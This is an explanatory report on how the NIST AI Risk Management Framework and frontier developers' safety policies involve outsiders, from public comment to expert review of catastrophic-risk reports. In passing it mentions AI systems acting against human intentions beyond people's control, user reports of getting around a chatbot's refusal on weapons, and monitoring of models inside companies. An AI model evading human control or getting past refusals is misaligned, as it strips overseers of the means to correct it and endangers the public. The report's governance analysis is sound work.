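# Stakeholder engagement and outside feedback in the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and in frontier AI safety frameworks

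## Risk frameworks for AI and the ways outsiders can take part

An AI risk framework is a document that sets out how an organization will find, judge and reduce the harm its AI systems could cause. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes one for anyone who builds or uses AI. The companies that develop the most capable models publish their own, which cover a short list of possible catastrophes. NIST encourages organizations to collect feedback from outsiders, including communities that a system may harm, and to use it in designing their systems. The companies' frameworks mainly describe decisions made by their own staff, with advice from experts the companies choose.

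### A general guide from a standards agency

Congress founded NIST in 1901 to improve the country's poor system of weights and measures, and the agency is now part of the Department of Commerce. It is not a regulator and, according to the entry *NIST* by the engineering association IEEE, does not enforce standards on anyone.

Risk management is the coordinated work an organization does to control its risks. People in the organization list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how bad each outcome would be, reduce the worst risks, and decide whether to accept the rest. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its AI framework, defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences.

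That framework is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, which Congress called for in a 2020 act and NIST released on 26 January 2023. It is voluntary and written for every sector and use, so the same text applies to a chatbot, a tumour detector and a program that sorts job applications. It has four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), and an online companion, the Playbook, suggests actions for each. The framework barely covers catastrophic risks, but NIST advises that where they are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organization can manage them.

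NIST is revising version 1.0 of the AI RMF, and in a July 2025 plan, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that a September 2026 executive order directed federal agencies to say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's topic page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence*, but the page still calls the framework the AI RMF.

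### Frontier frameworks

A frontier framework sets out how a developer of the most capable AI models will manage catastrophic risk. These frameworks began as company policy. METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework within months.

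Governments then took up the idea at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the document archive AGORA reproduces. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would name the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes "intolerable" unless reduced, and say what the company would do if they were reached. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could bring its risk below the thresholds.

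The signatories promised to set their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate. They also promised to explain "how, if at all," governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it. A company that gives the public no role can keep this second promise by saying so. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, the governments at Seoul separately planned to draw up proposals for shared risk thresholds with AI companies, civil society and academia.

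According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), four more companies had joined the original sixteen by the end of 2025, and twelve had published frameworks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observed in *International AI Safety Report* that most risk management of this kind was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with publishing fuller versions as legal deadlines in the US and the EU approached, but finds that some still lack quantitative thresholds. The documents also change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, five of them from 2026.

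Catastrophic risk means the risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths, vast economic damage or loss of control over AI systems (where AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer stop them). There is no agreed figure for "very large". In *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, gives severe harm to many people or economic damage of tens of billions of dollars as markers. It also cites the UK's National Risk Register, which counts an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. The forum adds three conditions for including a risk: the model must make the danger materially worse than existing tools do, there must be a credible path to the harm, and the harm could be sudden or impossible to undo.

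Few risks pass all of these tests. The usual ones are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that act or improve themselves beyond human control. Most frontier safety frameworks leave out discrimination in hiring, a standard concern under the AI RMF, though METR notes that NVIDIA's and Cohere's both mention unlawful discrimination.

Most frontier frameworks share one basic logic, which is easiest to follow with a biological example.

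1. The developer works out how a model might contribute to a catastrophe. Somebody with only basic training in biology might, say, use it to make a known pathogen.
2. It sets a capability threshold, meaning a level of model ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Here the threshold could be the ability to give such a novice meaningful help.
3. It tests its models, typically during training and before release, to see whether they are near the threshold.
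4. If a model gets there, the developer adds safeguards. It might train the model to refuse certain requests, and guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft.
5. Somebody decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer holds the model back or stops work on it.

Not every company commits to the whole sequence. Of the twelve frameworks METR compared in December 2025, nine contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

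Outsiders could in principle take part in any of the five steps. Knowledge of biology and of AI testing matters most in the first four. The last step instead requires a judgment about how much danger is worth accepting, which tests of a model's abilities cannot provide.

### How much risk is acceptable, and to whom

Risk tolerance is the amount of risk a decision-maker is willing to accept. Ideally, it is expressed as both a probability and a severity, since neither is very informative without the other.

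Suppose that one AI system has a one-in-ten chance each year of causing an accident that kills one person, and another has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 10,000. Both have an expected toll of 0.1 deaths a year, but many people would feel differently about them. A company might decide to accept no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills over 1,000 people. The second system exceeds that limit by a factor of ten. The limit doesn't cover the first system, so the company would need another rule for small accidents. No calculation shows that one in a million is the right limit, rather than one in a thousand or one in a billion.

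A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a risk tolerance sets how much risk is acceptable. The threshold "The model can help a novice make a known pathogen," for example, doesn't specify how many novices would try, how many would succeed or how many people would die. Nuclear engineers can often use records of how frequently components fail, but the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that estimates for frontier AI are more qualitative and rely on expert judgment. Developers therefore tend to express their risk tolerance in general terms, asking whether their safeguards "sufficiently" minimize a risk or "appropriately" mitigate it. In a footnote to the March 2025 edition of its comparison, METR pointed out that there was no consensus on an acceptable level of risk and no clear method for determining one.

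NIST doesn't set a numerical limit on risk either. It defines risk tolerance as the readiness of an organization or AI actor (its term for those with a role in an AI system's life cycle) to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives, and it lets them decide how much risk to accept. This definition works well when the organization that takes the risk also bears it, as when a firm risks its own money on a new product. It works less well when the risk is a pathogen, because the developer decides how much risk to accept while strangers bear most of the consequences.

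The public also bears the combined risk from all developers. If ten developers each limited their risk to one chance in a million per year, and those risks were independent, the public would face about one chance in 100,000 per year, a level no developer had chosen. The Frontier Model Forum describes a related problem called "risk creep," in which each new model adds only a little to the existing danger, but the small additions compound.

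The same association holds that decisions about acceptable risk go beyond technical considerations and require "inclusive public discourse" and input from diverse stakeholders. This is a notable concession from the developers' own trade body, but it is vague because the association does not specify who would take part or what power they would have.

### Five degrees of involvement

"Public engagement" can mean anything from a web page to a vote, and arguments about it often go wrong because people mean different things by it. Practitioners use graded scales to distinguish these meanings, such as the IAP2 Spectrum of Public Participation, which the Open Government Partnership's *OGP Participation Co-Creation Toolkit* (2019) includes. For AI, it is useful to distinguish five degrees of engagement.

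1. Being informed. The developer publishes and outsiders read. The Seoul signatories promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations, but may withhold details of how they carry out their commitments where disclosure would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit.
2. Reporting a problem. A user or independent researcher finds a fault and tells the developer, who decides what to do about it. An example would be someone who discovers a way around a chatbot's refusal to discuss weapons and sends in the details. The Seoul signatories also promised to give outsiders incentives to find and report such flaws.
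3. Expert review. Specialists whom the developer or a regulator has chosen assess a model or a plan. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot assessments of frontier risk.
4. Public consultation. Anyone may comment, and the body that asked keeps the decision. NIST made the AI RMF this way, with a formal request for information, workshops and several drafts open to public comment. It did so again in 2026 for templates that developers could use to document their AI systems for the public, as the American National Standards Institute reports in *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026).
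5. A share in the decision. Outsiders hold some of the power themselves. A developer would reach this degree if, say, it bound itself in advance to the risk tolerance chosen by a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people picked by lot who hear evidence and deliberate before they recommend anything.

The order reflects how formal a role outsiders have and how close they come to the decision, but it does not reliably rank their influence. Three biologists with early access to a model may well have more effect than 3,000 people who send in comments, and a single report of a serious flaw can delay a release. A developer can also skip levels. It could commission expert review without ever holding a public consultation, or consult widely while publishing very little.

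### Who counts as affected

NIST's advice on feedback gives particular attention to affected communities, meaning people who may be harmed by an AI system whether or not they use it. *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks*, an appendix to NIST's AI RMF, includes in this category everyone directly or indirectly affected by a system or by a decision based on its output.

The people affected by a hiring tool, an example NIST has used in presenting the framework, are fairly easy to identify. They are the applicants, especially groups the tool might score unfairly, such as older workers or people with a gap in their employment because of illness. The employer can contact applicants directly because it has their addresses. Unions and disability organizations can speak for many of them, and also know things the designers may not, such as why a two-year gap in a CV is a poor guide to how well somebody works.

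If a model could help someone start a pandemic, the people at risk include those who have never heard of the model and those in countries where the company has no customers. No organization represents them as a group. Few of them have any special knowledge of how the harm would come about, and none can describe living through it, because it hasn't happened. Loss of control over AI systems raises the same difficulty. NIST's appendix lists affected communities and the general public separately, but for risks like these they are the same people.

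A pandemic would not hit everyone equally. Old people, nurses and people in countries with weak health systems would probably fare worse, and a developer could seek out their views. But they would share the danger with everyone else, and their greater exposure would not make them the only people entitled to an opinion.

People draw opposite conclusions from the idea that everyone is exposed to these dangers. One is that perhaps no community has distinctive knowledge to offer, so the work belongs to specialists. The Frontier Model Forum leans this way when it argues that broad international agreement about these dangers makes them well suited to the methods of safety engineering. The other is that everyone has a claim to be heard on how much exposure is acceptable. These positions are partly compatible, since specialists could estimate the danger while a wider group decided how much of it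 to accept.

It is therefore an open question whether frontier frameworks lack public engagement entirely or provide for some degrees of it and leave out others. A separate question is whether the public should have a part in decisions about catastrophic risk and, if so, at which degree and in which decisions.

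## What the NIST framework says about outside feedback

In its framework, NIST asks organizations to listen to outsiders at nearly every stage of an AI system's life, but it is much less specific about what should result from their feedback.

### Thirteen clauses

The central part of the framework, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides the four functions into 72 numbered clauses. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and culture. Map establishes what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect. Measure covers testing and tracking, and Manage covers the organization's response to the risks it has found. Each clause describes a result to reach and leaves the method to the organization. Thirteen of the clauses relate most directly to feedback.

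| Clause | Whose views | When | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern 5.1 | People outside the team that developed or deployed the system | At any stage, under a standing policy | The organization collects, considers, prioritizes and integrates their feedback |
| Govern 5.2 | Relevant AI actors | Regularly | The team builds adjudicated feedback into design and implementation |
| Map 1.2 | People from varied disciplines and backgrounds | At the outset, while establishing context | The organization documents their participation |
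| Map 5.1 | People outside the team | While estimating impacts | Their feedback is one possible source of evidence on how likely and how large each impact is |
| Map 5.2 | Relevant AI actors | Regularly | Designated staff integrate feedback on good, bad and unexpected impacts |
| Measure 1.3 | Domain experts, users, AI actors outside the team, affected communities | During regular assessments | Consultation supports the assessment "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance" |
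| Measure 3.3 | End users and impacted communities | Once the system produces outcomes | Problem reports and appeals feed into the metrics for evaluating the system |
| Measure 4.1 | Domain experts and other end users | While choosing how to measure risks | Consultation informs the choice |
| Measure 4.2 | Domain experts and relevant AI actors | Across the life cycle | Their input helps check that the system works as intended |
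| Measure 4.3 | Relevant AI actors, including affected communities | Over time, alongside field data | The organization documents measurable improvements or declines |
| Manage 4.1 | Users and other relevant AI actors | After deployment | The organization captures and evaluates input, and provides for appeal and override |
| Manage 4.2 | Interested parties, including relevant AI actors | As the system is updated | Regular engagement forms part of continual improvement |
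| Manage 4.3 | Relevant AI actors, including affected communities | After an incident or error | The organization informs them, and tracks and responds to the problem |

Outside feedback from the Map stage could in principle stop a project, because Map comes before what NIST calls an initial "go/no-go decision" about whether to design, develop or deploy a system.

NIST wants outside feedback mostly because outsiders know things the team doesn't. Its introduction to Map lists eight benefits of hearing from a broad range of people, including checking the organization's assumptions about how people will use a system, recognizing when the system is working outside its intended setting, and anticipating uses nobody planned for. The main exception is the provisions for appeal in Measure 3.3 and Manage 4.1, since a person may want to contest a decision whether or not the developer learns anything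 from it. NIST does not argue in any of the thirteen clauses that people should have a say over a risk simply because they bear it.

The NIST framework also does not give outsiders a share in decisions. Manage 1.1, which covers the decision on whether development or deployment should proceed, does not mention them, and Govern 2.3 makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about risk. Of the five degrees of involvement, NIST's clauses go no further than consultation.

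The meaning of Govern 5.2 depends heavily on the word "adjudicated". Adjudicated feedback is feedback that somebody has weighed and decided on before it goes to the design team. NIST doesn't define the term in the clause, but in the second draft of the framework, from August 2022, it invited the public to submit additions to the Playbook "for adjudication on a rolling basis" and planned to review them twice a year.

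Some adjudication is hard to avoid, because outsiders contradict each other, some of them are mistaken, and engineers can't act on unsorted comments. But whoever adjudicates has most of the power, and the clause doesn't specify who that should be or what standard they should apply. Chris McClean of the consulting firm Avanade raised a version of this problem in notes on the 2022 draft, asking whether an organization could tell from the guidance how to rank a risk to its own financial reporting against the risk of unfairly denying somebody a loan. In the final text, Manage 1.2 has organizations rank risks by impact, likelihood and available resources, but it doesn't specify how to weigh other people's losses against the organization's own.

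### One complaint, from letter to reply

In an invented example, an employer uses a program to rank job applications. A disability organization writes to say that the program marks down people who stopped working because of illness. The organization wants the program to ignore gaps in employment and wants a person to read every application the program rejects.

1. Collection. The employer already has a channel for problem reports and appeals (Measure 3.3). A member of staff logs the letter there, together with 14 appeals from individual applicants who make the same point.
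2. Assessment. Analysts go through 2,000 past applications. Among people with similar qualifications, the program rejected 60% of those with a gap of more than a year and 35% of the others. The analysts write down how likely the harm is and how large (Map 5.1).
3. Adjudication. A product manager, a lawyer and a recruiter consider the two requests. They accept the first. They turn down the second as too expensive, but agree that a person will review any rejection if the applicant asks.
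4. Design change. The developers remove employment gaps from the program's inputs (Govern 5.2). In a new test the rejection rates are 38% and 36%. They document the improvement (Measure 4.3) and keep watching the figures after the new version goes live (Manage 4.1).
5. Reply. The employer tells the disability organization about the error and the repair (Manage 4.3).

The framework gives the least guidance on the last step. Manage 4.3 covers incidents and errors, so the employer should disclose the flaw it found. But none of the thirteen clauses calls on the employer to explain why it refused the second request, or gives the disability organization a way to challenge the refusal.

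The case also depends on past applications that the analysts could count. A developer deciding whether to release a model that might help someone make a pathogen has no such records. Map 5.1 covers expected uses as well as past ones, so a biologist or a worried citizen could send in a warning beforehand, but the people adjudicating it would have far less evidence than the analysts had.

### The Playbook's advice

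The Playbook is more practical. Its section on *Govern*, the framework's first function, recommends engaging stakeholders from the commissioning of a system to the end of its life cycle. One reason to start early is to help decide whether to pursue the project at all. NIST also thinks the work needs specialists trained in participatory and qualitative methods who can translate what they hear into terms a technical team can use.

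For Govern 5.1, NIST suggests several channels that offer outsiders quite different things. A bug bounty pays people for finding faults. A recourse mechanism lets people who have received a faulty output get it corrected. User research shows the developer how well the product works for its users. Only participatory engagement, which NIST describes as involving individuals and communities that may suffer negative impacts, clearly lets people give their views if they have never used the system and have no fault to report. NIST's reading list for the clause includes Microsoft's "community jury", a method in which people affected by a technology learn about a project, deliberate and give feedback on it. This is fairly similar to a citizens' assembly, although the company still makes the decision.

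The NIST Playbook also suggests, under Govern 1.5, ways for people to contest problematic outcomes and to opt out. These make sense for a hiring program but don't transfer well to catastrophic risk, because nobody can opt out of a pandemic and an appeal afterwards would be of little use.

The Playbook also describes targeted consultation with subject matter experts as "a complement to participatory findings", useful for spotting harms that staff had missed. This is the closest NIST comes to ranking public input against expert advice. It treats participation as the main activity and expert advice as a supplement, which is roughly the reverse of most company frameworks.

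NIST also warns about participation washing, which is consultation held for appearance, with no effect on the decision. It observes that organizations often treat engagement as a consultative practice, and that this attitude may inadvertently lead to participation washing. Yet NIST's own clauses mostly provide for consultation. Measures 1.3 and 4.1 both use a form of the word "consult", and the 2022 draft gave affected people "an important consultative role" in relation to those who build and run the system.

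NIST's remedy is openness about the purpose and goal of the exercise. This would help somewhat, because if a company announces that it will listen to views on the wording of a warning label but has already fixed the release date, people can decide whether to spend an evening on it. But openness would not give their views more influence. A stronger remedy would be to publish what people asked for next to what the organization did about it, but NIST doesn't include that among its suggested actions for Govern 5.1.

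NIST's advice on Govern 5.2 offers little guidance on how adjudication should work. Nearly all of it is about risk tolerance and how to allocate resources between riskier and safer systems. One suggested action does call for policies that ensure all relevant AI actors have "meaningful opportunities" to comment on design and implementation, but NIST doesn't explain what makes an opportunity meaningful.

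### Are the people at risk "AI actors"?

Several of the thirteen clauses apply to "relevant AI actors", so their reach depends on who counts as one. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) borrows a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which limits the term to people and organizations with "an active role" in a system's life cycle, such as those that deploy or operate it. Taken alone, this definition seems to exclude most people harmed by a system. For example, a job applicant turned down by a program they didn't know existed has played no active role in its life cycle.

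By contrast, the longer list in NIST's *Appendix A* includes end users, affected individuals and communities, advocacy groups and the general public under the heading "Additional AI actors". It also names members of impacted communities among the actors who carry out AI design, alongside data scientists and product managers. A few people from an affected community could therefore be AI actors in the full, active sense.

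The framework is inconsistent about whether affected communities and the general public count as AI actors. Measure 4.3 and Manage 4.3 both refer to "relevant AI actors, including affected communities", but Measure 1.3 lists AI actors and affected communities separately. According to the appendix entry on the general public, the public may motivate actions taken by "the AI actors", which suggests that the public is not among them.

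Affected communities probably count as AI actors, because the appendix heading and the wording of two clauses are more specific than the borrowed definition. The general public probably counts too, though the evidence is weaker. Being an AI actor doesn't give anyone a right to be heard, because the clauses cover only "relevant" AI actors and the organization decides who is relevant. NIST likewise describes the framework's primary audience as the people who perform or manage the design, development, deployment, evaluation and use of AI systems.

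### How the wording changed

The framework's wording became less clear between the second draft and the final version. NIST issued a concept paper in December 2021 and took comments on an initial draft until 29 April 2022 (NIST, 2022). It released the second draft on 18 August 2022, five months before the final version. In that draft, Govern 5 called for "robust stakeholder engagement", which became "robust engagement with relevant AI actors" in the final text. Govern 5.1 changed from "external stakeholder feedback" to feedback from "those external to the team", and Govern 5.2 changed from "adjudicated stakeholder feedback" to adjudicated feedback from relevant AI actors.

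NIST appears to have removed the word "stakeholder" throughout the Core, since it is missing even from passages unrelated to engagement policy. This explains the odd entry on the general public. The draft said the public may motivate actions by "the other stakeholders", which made the public a stakeholder too. Replacing that phrase with "the AI actors" left the public out of the group. This looks more like a side effect of editing than a decision to exclude anyone, but organizations have to work with the published wording.

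Other changes gave organizations more discretion. In the draft, carrying out the Map function "necessitates" engagement with external stakeholders, but in the final version engagement only enhances it. The draft of Measure 1.3 called for consulting users, outside stakeholders and affected communities in support of assessments, and NIST later qualified this with the phrase about organizational risk tolerance. Map 1.6 in the draft tied engagement to design work and called for "actionable user and community feedback" about unanticipated harm. Its successor, Map 5.2, also covers good effects but no longer mentions design or the community.

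Between August and January, NIST weakened the general expectation of engagement but added specific provisions that affected people could use. Two of the most useful were missing from the second draft: Measure 3.3, which includes a channel for reporting problems and appealing outcomes, and Manage 4.3, under which communities learn of incidents and errors. The draft appendix also didn't include members of impacted communities among the designers.

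### How strong the expectation is

The framework is voluntary, and NIST says its categories and clauses are not a checklist and lets organizations choose among them. A company could therefore truthfully say it uses the AI RMF without having any process under Govern 5.

A company that adopts Govern 5.1 could still read it narrowly. The phrase "those external to the team that developed or deployed the AI system" would include employees in other departments, so a developer could fairly claim to have met the wording if it circulated its plans to its own policy and security departments and took their comments seriously. The Playbook makes clear that NIST had a wider group in mind, because it refers to historically excluded populations, people with disabilities and people with limited internet access. But the Playbook only offers suggestions for carrying out a voluntary framework.

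Measure 1.3 has a different weakness. It has organizations consult affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", and NIST states in the Playbook that an organization's leadership sets that tolerance. This makes the argument for consultation somewhat circular. Leaders who are comfortable with a risk will see less need to consult the people exposed to it, who may be the most likely to tell them that they are too comfortable.

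NIST wants riskier systems to get more resources and more oversight, and its introduction to Map allows engagement with outsiders to vary with a system's risk level. By that logic, a system that could contribute to a catastrophe should get the most engagement. But a developer could accept this and still spend all the extra effort on expert testing. Measure 1.3 would allow this, provided the developer judged that its risk tolerance didn't make wider consultation necessary.

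Map 1.5 of the NIST framework has each organization, rather than the public, determine and document its own risk tolerance. The Playbook adds that laws, regulation, best practices or industry standards should inform that tolerance, but it doesn't list public opinion. The 2022 draft acknowledged that norms set by communities and policymakers can influence risk tolerances, but that influence doesn't require consultation or give anyone a formal role.

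As a benchmark, the AI RMF gives good support to the claim that developers should collect outside feedback about possible harms, weigh it and use it in design. But NIST leaves decisions about how much catastrophic risk is acceptable to the people who run the organization, as the companies' own frameworks generally do, so the AI RMF is poor support for the claim that the public should make them.

### The revision under way

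All of these provisions belong to version 1.0, which NIST is revising under the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. In mid-2026, NIST listed no draft of the new text on the framework's main page. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a proposal of 7 April 2026, was the newest addition to the series. It outlines a profile (a version of the guidance fitted to one field) for operators of critical infrastructure and doesn't revise the Core.

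In the White House's instruction, only the order to eliminate references to diversity, equity and inclusion bears on engagement. Govern 3 is the obvious target because it names all three in connection with an organization's workforce. Govern 3.1, which calls for decisions to be informed by a demographically diverse team, would probably be removed or changed too. Of the thirteen clauses on feedback, only Map 1.2 is clearly exposed, because it refers to demographic diversity. The appendix is also vulnerable where it lists experts in diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility among those who design AI systems.

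Govern 5, Measure 3.3 and Manage 4.3 contain none of these terms, so NIST could follow the instruction literally without changing the feedback process, the appeals channel or the notice of incidents. It could also interpret the instruction more broadly and cut language about affected communities, or use the revision to rework the provisions on engagement entirely.

The September 2026 order on the word "superintelligence" may lead to a smaller change. Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions alone for now, but NIST's "AI actor" could still become an "SI actor".

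The Playbook may matter more than the Core for outside feedback. Its notes on Govern 5.1 tell organizations to check that they have considered feedback from historically excluded populations, people with disabilities, older people and those with poor internet access. If NIST removes that list, an organization could satisfy Govern 5.1 with comments from whichever users are easiest to reach, even if the wording of the clause stays the same. NIST plans to update the Playbook only after it finishes revising the framework.

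## What frontier developers' frameworks say about outsiders

Anthropic and OpenAI both provide for outside experts to comment on catastrophic risk, and both have ways for outsiders to report faults. Neither company commits to consulting the public, and executives normally make the final decision at both. The companies differ mainly in when they require outside advice and how much the advisers can publish.

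### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Much of it concerns Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In each one, Anthropic describes the dangers of its models and the safeguards against them, and explains whether it believes the benefits to the world justify the remaining risks.

Anthropic's specialists draft the report and collect comments from colleagues. They will "usually also" seek feedback from "trusted external parties with relevant expertise". The report and comments then go to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and what Anthropic will do about developing or releasing models. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a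 majority of the board.

The board and the trust must also approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger other developers already create.

The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive outside comments before deciding, so the comments can still affect the decision. But Anthropic doesn't commit to publishing the comments or explaining what it did with them. On the five-degree scale, this is fairly informal expert review.

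The trust comes closest to giving people outside management a share in the decision, but it is more a check on executives than a way for the people at risk to be heard. Its veto applies only to cases that rely on marginal risk, and the policy doesn't direct the trustees to seek anyone else's views.

### When Anthropic must bring in reviewers

Anthropic also has a more formal procedure, external review, in which an outside organization reads a nearly complete version of a Risk Report and publishes its opinion. The company calls this an experiment and hopes to make it routine. For now, it only has to complete a review if a report meets two conditions:

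- The report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automating AI research.
- The public version leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. The CEO, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each make this finding.

Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review of any Risk Report.

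The capability condition doesn't cover all of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic has a separate threshold for models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new chemical or biological weapons, and crossing only that threshold doesn't trigger a compulsory review.

The same condition became harder to interpret in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic determined that it had met the research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In the system card (a technical report on a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic says it doesn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it is uncertain. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. But the duty to hold a review depends on whether a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold. Read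 literally, the policy would let Anthropic declare the threshold met without having to hold a review until such a model exists.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, and the trust must approve them. The reviewers need significant experience with tests for dangerous AI abilities. Neither the reviewing organization nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic also wants to avoid reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. These protections are sensible, but the experience requirement seems to rule out a public health agency or a nurses' union with no background in testing AI.

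The reviewers write a public report on whether Anthropic provided enough information, how strong its reasoning is, which of its main claims they dispute and how it could reduce the risks further. They also judge whether the redactions are reasonable. They can publish what they like except confidential information, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review. A reviewer could therefore dispute the claim that a model's benefits justify its risks, but Anthropic doesn't commit to replying.

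The timing limits what a review can change. If the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved a report on 1 March and sent it to the board and the trust on 3 March, the reviewers would receive it by 10 March, and Anthropic would ask for their comments by 9 April. By then the company would have made its decision, and many of the models in the report would already be in public use, because Risk Reports cover everything Anthropic has released. The comments could still influence the next decision. Anthropic says it will try to move toward finishing external reviews before the board and the trust look at a report, and may require this later.

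About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were wise.

### METR's reviews in practice

Readers can't tell from the policy alone whether a word like "usually" describes a firm habit or a hope, or whether anyone changed a plan because of what an outsider told them. METR's published reviews provide some evidence on both points.

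In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. In May, METR (2026) published the original review and an updated version. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines anticipated in the update. This suggests that expert criticism can change Anthropic's reports, though it is weaker evidence that criticism changes what the company builds or releases.

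METR then reviewed the same subject in the August report as part of a wider assessment, for which Anthropic gave it extensive private data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The trust had not used its power to request a review of the August report, as the commentator thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

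METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable worry. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Still, the public has to take METR's word for much of its assessment of the risk.

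The published part still had some effect. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment raised concern in the field about how close leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and that some people called for new regulation. Expert review can support public debate even when the company gives the public no role.

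### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI divides its rules between the *Preparedness Framework*, which covers the most serious risks, and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations. When OpenAI published the newer document, it described the older one as the foundation of its approach.

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI engages with specialists "across and beyond" the company. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. Outside specialists can inform these recommendations but don't vote on them. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

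OpenAI gives more detail about outsiders in the Frontier Governance Framework. The company "may solicit" input from external experts "and other stakeholders" when it assesses risks or decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. "Other stakeholders" is the broadest description of outside advisers in either company's framework, since it could include anyone exposed to the danger. But the passage is headed "Input from external experts", and its examples are all expert work, such as independent evaluations, stress tests of safeguards and commissioned research. Because of the word "may", OpenAI could also follow the framework without asking anyone.

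Under a separate provision, OpenAI takes feedback, where appropriate, from academic researchers, independent experts, industry bodies and government agencies, including the European Commission, when deciding which catastrophes to plan for. Governments could represent the public, at least indirectly, but OpenAI doesn't describe any way for members of the public to propose a risk directly.

When OpenAI accepts a risk, it documents its reasons and the conditions under which they might no longer hold. Recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and from external experts inform this justification "as available and appropriate", so the process again allows for external experts but does not guarantee that they will be consulted.

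OpenAI names NIST's AI RMF as one of the standards that inform its approach, but it did not adopt NIST's provisions on affected communities. Except in the phrase about "other stakeholders", it uses "stakeholders" to mean national security bodies and its own departments.

### Assessors inside the companies

Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules. The existing Preparedness Framework stayed in use in the meantime, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, applied it to designate Astra as the company's first model with a critical level of cybersecurity capability.

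OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) calls for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). At the time, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) focuses on technical controls, such as isolating models during research and monitoring their use inside the company.

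OpenAI made a more important change for outsiders through a separate program. In September, its CEO, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. That month the company also published four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but it could also postpone embarrassing findings that attackers couldn't use.

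OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organizations for the pilot. They are to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models (roughly, whether the models behave as their developers intend). Topics in the protocols include conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

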